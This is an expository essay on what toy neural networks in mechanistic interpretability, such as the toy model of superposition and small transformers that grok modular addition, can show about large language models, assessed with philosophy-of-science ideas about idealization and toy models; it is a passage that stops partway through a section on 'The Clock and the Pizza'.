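# What toy models in interpretability can show about large language models: an assessment from the philosophy of scientific modelling

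## Toy models in interpretability and the question they raise

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the inside of trained neural networks to work out how they produce their outputs. Its researchers care most about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but the clearest demonstrations of some of the field's central ideas come from networks up to a billion times smaller. Physicists, biologists and economists have long used models that are obviously much simpler than the things they represent, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about what people can learn from such models. Those arguments bear on how far a finding about a tiny network applies to frontier language models, which are the largest and most capable of their time.

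### Networks, activations and features

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. Its input is a list of numbers, which passes through a series of steps called layers. A language model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into such a list. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). If x is the incoming list, W the table of weights and b the list of biases, the layer computes ReLU(Wx + b). The results are the layer's activations, and the next layer takes them as its input. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's output with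 the desired one (for a language model, the next piece of a text) and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

The activations of a layer with m neurons are m numbers, which define a point in an m-dimensional space called the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons. With two neurons, "the first neuron alone" is one direction and "both neurons equally" is another. Some directions have a recognisable meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the familiar example of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a result close to the embedding of "queen".

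Interpretability researchers call such a recognisable property a feature, though they use the word loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that "feature" sometimes means something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a positive tone. Philosophers would call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The safest definition includes both. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually assume that a direction in activation space represents it. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not firmly commit to any.

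Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues observed that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in language models. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so a layer with two neurons that represents three features has to let some of their directions overlap. When one feature is active, features whose directions overlap with it also look slightly active, an error known as interference.

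Superposition is one hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons exist, but the existence of these neurons does not prove it. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on "incidental" polysemanticity, in which features end up sharing neurons even though the network has enough neurons for all of them. The survey lists other possible causes, including redundancy that arises in training and correlations in natural data.

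### Why researchers turned to small networks

The developer of a language model can look up every one of its weights, but doing so explains very little. People specify how a model learns, but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, so the finished weights are numbers without labels. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion weights, and inspecting one per second without a break would take about 5,500 years.

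Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe neural networks at a higher level than individual weights. Williams and colleagues connect this aim to what philosophers call mechanistic explanation, which describes a system's parts, what they do, and how their organisation produces the system's behaviour. They also note that researchers often look inside a network because many algorithms can perform any given task, so the network's success does not reveal how it succeeds. Researchers use the word circuit for a set of connected components that together carry out a function.

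Finding the right parts is hard once features overlap. According to the summary in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), Bricken and colleagues decomposed a single layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and Templeton and colleagues later extracted roughly 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. Both teams used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a much longer list. Even a good list of features does not explain the connections between them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, distinguishes explaining why a model behaved as it did on one example from explaining the model more broadly. Olah and colleagues had come to see interference among the weights as a central obstacle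 to moving from the first to the second, and they studied it in toy models.

Much of this work uses two families of small network. The first is the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues built to find out whether and when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. One version compresses twenty features into five dimensions, using 100 weights and 20 biases. Nobody has a verified list of the features in a real network, so the researchers invented their own, set how often each occurred and how much each mattered, and generated training data to match.

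The second family consists of small networks trained on an exactly defined task, such as addition modulo a prime number (addition on a clock face with a prime number of hours). Barez and colleagues place this work in the period when interpretability research was expanding from image models to language models. The researchers know the right answer to every question but do not supply a method for reaching it. The network has to learn one during training, and the researchers then have to work out what it learned.

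In the toy model of superposition, researchers can easily check a claim that a direction represents a particular feature, because they chose the features themselves. For the same reason, the toy model cannot show which features a language model has. A network trained on modular addition can learn an algorithm its makers had not thought of, but its task has an exact specification and a single right answer to every question, and most of what people ask of a language model has neither.

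The toy models that Elhage and colleagues studied are themselves neural networks, so they show that some neural networks have the properties the team found. But the team acknowledged that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### What makes a model a toy

Scientists use the term "toy model" without disrespect. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) characterise toy models as strongly idealized, extremely simple in that they represent only a few of the factors responsible for what happens, and about some phenomenon in the world, their target. The boundary is vague because models vary continuously, and independently, in how simple and how idealized they are. Toy models are extreme in both respects.

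Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation is one of their central examples. Two kinds of agent start at random places on a grid. An agent moves to an empty spot nearby whenever fewer than about 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After a few rounds, the agents have sorted into separate blocks. Schelling took this to explain how segregation can arise among people who hold no strongly racist attitudes and would even prefer a mixed city. Real people, however, do not live on a grid and cannot move house whenever they are dissatisfied, and the model leaves out income and education.

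The toy model of superposition fits the three marks, since researchers built it to learn about superposition in real networks. A network trained on modular addition fits them less well. By itself it is just a small neural network that does modular addition, and it does not misrepresent anything. It becomes a model, and a toy one, only when someone uses it to learn about something else, such as how a language model calculates or how training produces algorithms in general. Its idealizations then depend on which target the researcher has in mind.

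An idealization is an assumption that the modeller knows to be false of the target, and it can be made in two ways. The first is omission, which philosophers call Aristotelian idealization. A model of a pendulum leaves out the pendulum's colour, which is harmless, and a model of a planet's orbit may leave out the pull of the other planets, which does affect the orbit. Philosophers dispute whether omissions count as falsehoods. *Models in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports the view of Jones and Godfrey-Smith that a pure omission involves no claim about the part left out and so nothing untrue, while Cartwright and others allow that neglecting a real cause can amount to a false statement. The second way is distortion, which philosophers call Galilean idealization. Examples include the economist's perfectly rational agents, infinitely large populations and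 frictionless planes.

Most toy models both omit and distort parts of what they represent. The toy model of superposition omits almost everything that characterizes a language model, including the text. It also distorts, because whenever a feature is present, the researchers draw its strength uniformly from the range between 0 and 1, a choice they call arbitrary.

### Three reasons to idealize

The distinction between omission and distortion concerns what a modeller does to the target. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, instead sorted idealizations by their purpose and the representation the modeller ultimately wants. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, describe his three kinds as follows.

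Galilean idealization introduces distortions because the problem would otherwise be too hard to compute. The ultimate goal is a complete and accurate description, so the distortions should disappear as mathematics and computers improve. Minimalist idealization keeps only the core causal factors, which make a difference to whether the phenomenon occurs and to its essential character. For example, Boyle's law for gases assumes that molecules never collide. At low pressure the collisions make no difference to the result, so a scientist who wants an explanation has no reason to put them back. Multiple-models idealization means building several models that contradict one another, each with its own false assumptions, because no single model can be precise, general and accurate at once. Weisberg's example is the United States National Weather Service, which used three inconsistent models because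 together they gave better forecasts than any one of them.

Rohwer and Rice think the list is missing an entry. They argue that some models in evolutionary biology explore an invented situation to show that something is possible. These models are not meant to describe any actual population accurately, and making them more realistic would not help to show that possibility.

The literature uses "Galilean" in two senses without always distinguishing them. In the broad sense, it covers any distortion, as opposed to an omission. In Weisberg's narrower sense, which he takes from Ernan McMullin, it covers only distortions made to keep a model tractable, which scientists should later remove. According to the Stanford entry, Batterman and Rice hold that some distortions cannot be removed without dismantling the model, and these are Galilean only in the broad sense. It is clearer to say "distortion"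 for the broad sense and keep "Galilean" for the narrow one.

The distinction matters for small networks because the two justifications call for different evidence. *Toy Models of Superposition* spreads feature strengths evenly but notes that other distributions would have been just as natural, so a researcher can swap in one of those and see whether the results survive. Replacing false assumptions with more accurate ones, step by step, is called de-idealization. The invented features are harder to replace with a language model's true features, because that would require a trustworthy list of them, and researchers invent features because they lack such a list. A promise to remove this idealization later therefore does little to justify it until someone explains how. Philosophers also disagree about whether removal is necessary. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua 2026) argues that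 the standard account of de-idealization has itself become too idealized, and that looser procedures found in physics can also justify using a false model.

### The sceptic's challenge

Reutlinger and colleagues ask whether toy models are more than "mathematized science fiction". They reason that a toy model is literally false of its target, while most accounts of explanation require explanatory statements to be true, or at least approximately true. A toy model therefore appears unable to explain its target. Its predictions cannot easily justify it either, since most toy models are unsuited to precise quantitative forecasts and there is little reason to trust a forecast that rests on assumptions known to be false.

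They answer that toy models give scientists two grades of understanding. Some models show how a phenomenon actually comes about, and others show only how it could. In *It's not a game*, Nguyen (2019) argues that the puzzle arises only if we assume that a model must resemble its target to represent it accurately, and he rejects that assumption. On his view, a simple model can be as accurate as a complicated one, and differs mostly in giving up precision for generality.

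Neither answer was written with small neural networks in mind. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* applies the idea of a toy model to surrogate models, which are simple models that imitate the outputs of an opaque system. The networks of Elhage and colleagues do not imitate any particular system's outputs. They also differ from Schelling's grid, whose agents are not people. A small ReLU network is a real neural network, trained by the same general procedure as a large one. This helps a little against the sceptic, because it means that superposition does occur in at least one trained network. But the sceptic's question still applies in full to any claim about language models.

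Asking what a toy network shows about a language model can mean asking what it represents, what it explains, if anything, or what it suggests. The question of representation covers which parts of the toy stand for which parts of the language model, and what this implies about those parts. A toy may also suggest a concept or an experiment that nobody would otherwise have thought of, which can be valuable even if the toy turns out to be wrong about its target. A model may do one of these things without the others. Batterman and Rice hold that certain highly simplified models explain without representing anything, though according to the Stanford entry, other philosophers doubt this is possible.

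A further question is what a result about the small network allows us to conclude about the large one. Interpretability researchers have no settled principles for answering this, even when both networks are language models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks which other language models are likely to contain a circuit found in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and what could justify the answer. He finds that there isn't even a clear account of what a representative sample of language models would be. Trott identifies a model by its architecture, parameters and training data, and a toy network differs from a frontier model in all three.

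## The toy model of superposition, step by step

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions and still recover them. They wrote that researchers could comfortably dismiss the superposition hypothesis if it could not. A network that succeeded might also show when superposition appears. The experiment takes only a few lines of algebra to describe, and the smallest case needs no computer.

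### The data and the network

The input is a list x of n numbers, one for each invented feature. The researchers thought of this list as the activations of a much larger, ideal network in which every feature has its own neuron, and asked whether a smaller layer could hold the same information. Each number xᵢ is zero with probability S, meaning the feature is absent. Otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. S is the feature's sparsity, and p = 1 − S is its density, or how often it is present. In most of the experiments, all features have the same sparsity, and each is present or absent independently of the others.

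These choices reflect three beliefs about real features. The first is that most features are rare. Most words in a text, for example, have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. The second is that features outnumber neurons, since a language model could benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing. The third is that some features matter more than others. A network that sorts photographs of dogs by breed gains a lot from detecting floppy ears and very little from detecting many other properties. Each feature in the toy model therefore has a number Iᵢ for its importance.

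The network first compresses the n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n:

h = Wx

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i in the m-dimensional space, so h is the sum of the directions of all active features, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The network then tries to recover the original list:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

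Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each feature's direction, which becomes the estimate of that feature. Two features at right angles do not affect each other's estimates. For any other pair, the matching entry of WᵀW gives the strength of the interference. For a feature that the network does not store, the bias b can supply the average value as a fixed guess. For stored features, a slightly negative bias pushes weak interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

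Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, weighted by importance:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

As a baseline, *Toy Models of Superposition* also trains a linear version of the model, which is identical except that it has no ReLU. Mathematicians already understood this version well. Its best solution is to keep the m most important features and drop the rest, much as principal component analysis summarises data by a few main directions. The paper justifies adding the ReLU on the grounds that real networks apply an activation function when they compute with their features.

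### Two features in one dimension

Suppose there are two features and one hidden dimension, so W consists of two numbers. The bias is zero, the first feature has importance 1, the second has importance I, and both have density p. Elhage and colleagues compared three natural arrangements.

With W = [1, 0], the network stores the first feature perfectly and drops the second. It always outputs zero for the second feature, so the squared error is x₂². When the feature is present, its value is a random number between 0 and 1, whose square is 1/3 on average. The feature is present a fraction p of the time and its error is weighted by I, so the average loss is Ip/3. By the same reasoning, W = [0, 1] drops the first feature and gives an average loss of p/3.

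With W = [1, −1], the network stores the two features in opposite directions. The hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When only the first feature is present, the first output is exactly x₁, and the ReLU turns the second from −x₁ into the correct value, zero. The same holds when only the second feature is present. Errors arise only when both are present, which happens with probability p². If x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.3, for example, the outputs are 0.4 and 0, and both are wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two strengths. When both features are present, the square of the smaller strength is 1/6 on average, so the expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

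Halving the density therefore halves the cost of dropping a feature but cuts the cost of opposites to a quarter. Opposites are the cheapest of the three arrangements when

p < 2·min(1, I)/(1 + I)

If the second feature has an importance of 0.1, the threshold is a density of about 0.18. At a density of 0.1, storing the two features as opposites gives a loss of 0.0018, while dropping the second feature gives a loss of 0.0033. At a density of 0.5, storing them as opposites gives a loss of 0.046, while dropping the second gives 0.017. If the two features are equally important, the threshold is 1, so storing them as opposites gives a lower loss than dropping one at any density below 1.

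Without the ReLU, representing the two features in opposite directions is worse than dropping one. The outputs are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so the first is always wrong by x₂ and the second by x₁, even when only one feature is present. With equal importances, the opposite arrangement has a loss of 2p/3, while dropping a feature has a loss of p/3. Greater sparsity doesn't help, because both losses shrink at the same rate. Unequal importances don't help either, because the loss for the opposite arrangement becomes (1 + I)p/3, which is still more than the loss from dropping the less important feature.

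Larger networks face the same trade-off. Drawing on earlier mathematical work on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues wrote the loss of the linear version roughly as a sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first term shrinks as the length of each feature's direction, ‖Wᵢ‖, approaches 1, so it rewards the network for storing features. The second term grows when two directions overlap, whether they point partly the same way or partly opposite ways. In a linear network, the second term removes any benefit from storing more features than there are dimensions.

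For the ReLU version, the team sorted the possible inputs by the number of active features. When features are very sparse, nearly every input that matters has just one active feature. For a feature i active at full strength, the interference with feature j is then Iⱼ·ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)², which is zero whenever the two directions point away from each other and the bias is not positive. A small negative bias also removes the interference when Wⱼ · Wᵢ is slightly positive. The network can therefore represent extra features with almost no added loss, as long as they seldom appear together. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), a later account of the same network, likewise describes the ReLU as essential because it suppresses small interference.

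### Why the switch counts as a phase change

When I is 0.1, plotting each arrangement's loss against density gives a straight line, Ip/3, for dropping the second feature and a curve, (1 + I)p²/6, for giving the two features opposite weights. The curve starts below the line and crosses it at a density of about 0.18, so the lowest achievable loss follows the curve up to the crossing and the line after it. At the crossing, the lowest loss is continuous, but its slope halves from 2I/3 to I/3, and the best weights jump from [1, −1] to [1, 0].

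Physicists call a transition first-order when the quantity a system minimises stays continuous but its slope jumps. Melting ice is the standard example. Elhage and colleagues used "phase change" loosely to mean any discontinuous change, not in the stricter sense that applies to infinitely large systems.

*Toy Models of Superposition* then compares the calculation with trained networks. The second feature's importance ranged from 0.1 to 10, and the density from 1 down to 0.01. Ten networks were trained at each combination, and the results were averaged after discarding the network with the highest loss. The results fell into the regions that the calculation predicts, where the second feature is either not represented, stored in superposition or represented alone in the dimension. Three features in two dimensions produced similar boundaries.

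The calculation compares only three arrangements, but a network can also use weights in between. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without a bias exactly. He found a further solution, W ≈ [1/√2, 1/√2], when features are common and both matter. The two features then share one direction, and the network outputs half their sum for each. With equal importances the loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the loss from storing the features in opposite directions once the density exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. McGrath also found that one of the transitions is continuous, with the best weights moving smoothly as sparsity changes, while the switch between opposite directions and the shared direction appears to be discontinuous. The sharp boundary at 0.18 therefore depends on comparing only those three arrangements,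 and only some of that sharpness remains when the weights are free to vary.

### From five features to four hundred

With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the solutions are easy to draw. When the features are always present, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon.

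The next experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear model always represented only the five most important features. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always present, but began to store extra features as sparsity increased. The less important features shared dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, while the most important still had dimensions to themselves. At high sparsity every feature overlapped with others, and negative biases appeared. A larger experiment with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

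To study the arrangements more closely, the team made all features equally important and trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions. They estimated the number of stored features by adding up the squares of all the weights, because a stored feature contributes about 1 to the total and a dropped one about 0. Dividing 30 by this total gives the average number of dimensions per stored feature. As features became sparser, the average fell, but it levelled off at 1 and again at 1/2, the value for pairs of opposites. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a study of the same network with equal importances, distinguishes partial representation, where some features overlap and the network drops others, from full representation, where it stores them all.

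An average can hide differences between features, so Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a single feature:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network stores feature i. The denominator adds up how strongly every feature, including feature i, lies along the line of Ŵᵢ. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1/1 = 1, and each feature in a pair of opposites scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

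The scores clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction matched a shape whose corners are the tips of the feature directions. It equals the number of dimensions the shape occupies divided by the number of its corners:

- 3/4 for a tetrahedron, with four features in three dimensions
- 2/3 for a triangle, with three features in two dimensions
- 1/2 for a pair of opposites, with two features in one dimension
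- 2/5 for a pentagon, with five features in two dimensions
- 3/8 for a square antiprism, a cube with one face twisted, with eight features in three dimensions

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons settle on a sphere. Minimising interference is a similar problem when the stored features are equally important, have directions of length 1 and need no bias, because it then amounts to spreading points over a sphere under an unusual law of repulsion. Larger arrangements often combine smaller shapes at right angles, which prevents interference between them.

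Identical features are convenient but unrealistic, and the team expected superposition in real networks to be less uniform. They made one of the pentagon's five features rarer than the rest. The pentagon stretched gradually until that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. The network then dropped the rare feature and arranged the other four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. In general, the network tended to place features that always occur together at right angles and features that never occur together in opposite directions. When there was too little room, it sometimes merged two features that occur together into one direction.

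The geometry also affected training. Individual features jumped from one dimensionality to another, and the loss dropped when they did. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth learning curves of larger networks consist of many such small jumps, but they did not test the idea on a large network.

### Computing with overlapping features

The network described so far only stores features and returns them, and its hidden layer has no meaningful neurons. Rotating all the directions in W together leaves WᵀW, and therefore every output, unchanged, so no single axis is special. The network is therefore poorly suited to studying polysemantic neurons. The team first tried adding a ReLU to the hidden layer. This made individual neurons meaningful, but it only hindered copying the input, and training produced weights that worked around it.

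They therefore gave the network a task that requires a ReLU: computing the absolute value of every feature. Feature strengths now range from −1 to 1, and separate tables of weights handle compression and recovery:

h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network can compute one absolute value exactly with two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values exactly. When features were always present, each neuron responded to a single feature. When each feature was present 3% of the time, a few neurons were highly polysemantic and handled the less important features. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic, and the network still computed a useful approximation.

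In one recurring pattern, the weights concentrate the interference in one output, where the network can cancel it. A neuron reads one feature with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of −1/2, then writes them out with weights of 1/2 and 2. Each feature comes back at its proper strength, but the first leaks into the second's output at four times its strength, while the second leaks into the first's at only a quarter. When the first feature causes this leak, another neuron pushes the second output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

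This experiment supports a stronger claim than the storage experiments, because the network transforms features while they overlap. It does not show how much computation superposition makes possible. Elhage and colleagues could not compare losses across sparsity levels, since changing the sparsity also changes the task. They also left open whether absolute value is representative or idiosyncratic. Each absolute value depends on only one feature, whereas a language model has to combine features.

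### What the model idealizes

The table sorts the model's main idealizations into omissions and distortions. This classification is an interpretation, since the original paper does not use those terms.

| Assumption in the basic model | What differs in a language model | Kind | Alternative tried in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input number is one known feature | The input is text, and nobody has a verified list of features | Distortion | None |
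| Features occur independently | Many features occur together or exclude one another | Distortion | Linked and mutually exclusive features |
| All features are equally sparse | Some features are far rarer than others | Distortion | One feature rarer or more common than the rest |
| Strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1 | The true distribution is unknown and probably uneven | Distortion | A range from −1 to 1, for absolute value |
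| Each feature has a fixed importance | A feature's usefulness depends on the text around it | Distortion | Equal and declining importances, but always fixed |
| The task is to return the input | The task is to predict the next piece of text | Distortion | Absolute value |
| The same weights compress and recover | Separate weights write and read information | Distortion | Separate weights, for absolute value |
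| The hidden layer has no activation function | Some layers have one, and so have meaningful neurons | Omission | A ReLU in the hidden layer |
| There is one step of compression | Many layers build on one another's results | Omission | None |

*Toy Models of Superposition* relaxes most of these assumptions one or two at a time, and later toy models relax others. The two assumptions it leaves in place are among the hardest to remove. The toy model's list of features is fixed before training begins, whereas a language model's list is a product of training, because earlier layers have to construct the features that later layers use.

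The toy model also assumes that networks represent features as directions. The table omits this assumption because nobody knows it to be false. The equation h = Wx gives every feature exactly one direction, so the experiment cannot test the assumption.

Some of the tidiest results also depend on selection. For the small networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer, the team trained 1,000 networks at each setting and displayed the one with the lowest loss, though they reported that typical solutions were often similar. Nobody can train a frontier language model 1,000 times and keep the best, so the best arrangement may be a poor guide to the one that training reaches.

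### What the researchers expected to carry over

Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition was likely to occur in real networks, as was the mixture of polysemantic neurons and neurons that serve a single feature. They thought that the link to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, would perhaps occur there too. In the toy model, vulnerability to such inputs more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. But they acknowledged that there are good explanations of adversarial examples that do not involve superposition.

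They were much less sure about the geometry and the jumps during training. They said the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and saw a good chance that it was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. A later note by two of the team, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, gives their caution some support. Cleaner shapes often seemed to emerge when more features had to fit in the available space and training lasted longer, so the shapes depend on details of the set-up as well as on superposition.

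The team cited the toy model's agreement with earlier observations of real networks as evidence that it was useful. Polysemantic neurons often sit in the same layer as neurons with one clear meaning. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, and the team suggested this is because later layers detect rarer things. In language models, by contrast, neurons in the first of the relevant layers are often extremely polysemantic, and the team again suggested this is because their features are very sparse.

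This agreement gives the model little support, because polysemantic neurons prompted the superposition hypothesis and the model was built to produce them. The explanations also appeal to sparsity in the late layers of one kind of network and the early layers of the other, and nobody had measured the sparsity in either case. An independent estimate of how sparse and how important real features are would allow a much harder test, and the team listed how to get such an estimate among its open questions.

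The same gap affects the paper's most practical conclusion. "Toy Models of Superposition" argues that if superposition begins at a phase change, every network may have a regime without superposition, and researchers might be able to push a network into it. In the toy model, adding a penalty on hidden activations is an easy way to remove superposition, but it raises the loss. The team expected that something similar could work in real networks but warned that performance would suffer greatly, because many features of language are extremely rare. They used themselves as examples, since language models know about them even though they have modest public profiles and presumably come up less than once in a million pieces of text.

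## Small networks trained on modular arithmetic

The most closely studied task in the second family of small networks is addition modulo a prime number p. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2, because the count goes back to zero when it reaches 7.

### A sudden improvement long after memorisation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. A transformer first turns each piece of the input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention heads then pass information between the embeddings, in proportions that depend on their contents, and a layer of neurons processes the result. Here the input had three pieces: a, b and an equals sign. Each embedding was 128 numbers long, and the network had one layer with four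 attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. It output a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score counted as its answer.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The team trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. They also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it reduces the error enough to offset the shrinkage.

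The network soon answered all the training questions correctly, but its accuracy on the test questions stayed low for thousands of epochs, or passes through the training data. During this time it had memorised its answers without learning to add. After about 10,000 epochs, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and named it grokking.

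### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the network had turned addition into rotation. Addition modulo 7 illustrates this. If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly round a circle, each step is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 sits at about 257.1 degrees and 4 at about 205.7. These angles add up to about 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2.

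The network does not hold the angles themselves. It holds each number's coordinates on the circle, which are a cosine and a sine, and two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Here w = 2πk/p, where the frequency k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2.

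In the trained network, the embeddings supply the sines and cosines of a and b. The attention heads and neurons combine them into the sine and cosine of a + b. The last set of weights then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
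|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 0.40 | −0.28 | 2 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer, 2, has the highest score, but its neighbours 1 and 3 are only 0.38 behind. The circle for k = 3 arranges the numbers in a different order and puts 1 and 3 almost opposite 2. Adding the two sets of scores widens the lead to 1.60. Adding the scores for k = 2 as well gives the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer a score of −0.5.

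The loss falls as the correct answer's score moves further ahead of the others, even when the network already answers correctly, because the loss depends on the probability that the scores give to the correct answer. A network could also widen this gap by scaling up all the scores from a single frequency, but that takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes.

The problem is worse modulo 113, where two wrong answers score 0.998 whichever single frequency the network uses. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35.

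### Testing the explanation by removing parts

A pattern in the weights could be a by-product that the network doesn't use. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced or deleted parts of the network and measured the effect on its test loss, which started at about 0.00000024. A network that gave each of the 113 possible answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.7.

The final weights relied almost entirely on ten directions in the neurons' activation space, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while deleting only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each built from sines and cosines of one frequency, raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

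The researchers then edited the network's output scores directly. Removing any one of the five frequencies clearly harmed performance, while keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%. This improvement matters little in practice because the network was already almost perfect, but it suggests that the deleted parts were noise or leftovers from memorisation.

The tests on the final scores show that the output has the form the explanation predicts. A network could produce scores of that form by another method, so the tests on neurons are better evidence about how this network computes them. The neuron tests are less complete, however, because 79 neurons did not fit the formulas well enough for the team to replace them.

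### What happened during the delay

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they could look for traces of it earlier in training. At each stage they calculated the loss using only the five final frequencies, then calculated it on the training questions with those five removed. The first loss shows how well the general method works at that stage, and the second shows how well the network does without it.

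For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training questions and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, its performance on those questions depended increasingly on the frequencies, although test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only in the next phase, when weight decay removed most of what remained of the memorised solution. The general method had therefore been developing for thousands of epochs before the jump.

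Grokking also depended on the set-up. Networks without weight decay or a similar constraint never reached the general solution. Networks trained on 60% or more of the questions generalised without delay, while those trained on 20% or less had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With a modulus of 401, 30% of the questions made a much larger training set, and the networks generalised straight away.

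Barez and colleagues describe an explanation by Varma and colleagues that fits this pattern. The network develops both a memorising circuit and a general one, and weight decay favours whichever gets good results from smaller weights. Memorising requires larger weights as the number of training questions grows, while a general method does not. Varma and colleagues also used this explanation to predict two effects, which they then observed. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when its training set shrinks, and in "semi-grokking", the delayed improvement stops short of full accuracy.

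Researchers cannot yet use these findings to predict when a jump will come. They know the five frequencies only once training has finished, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict the timing.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The rotation method multiplies the coordinates of a by those of b. Attention can do this because it multiplies the content of one list by a proportion that depends on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what a network would do without that ability by training two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention always used equal proportions. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and learned the task perfectly, but they used different methods.

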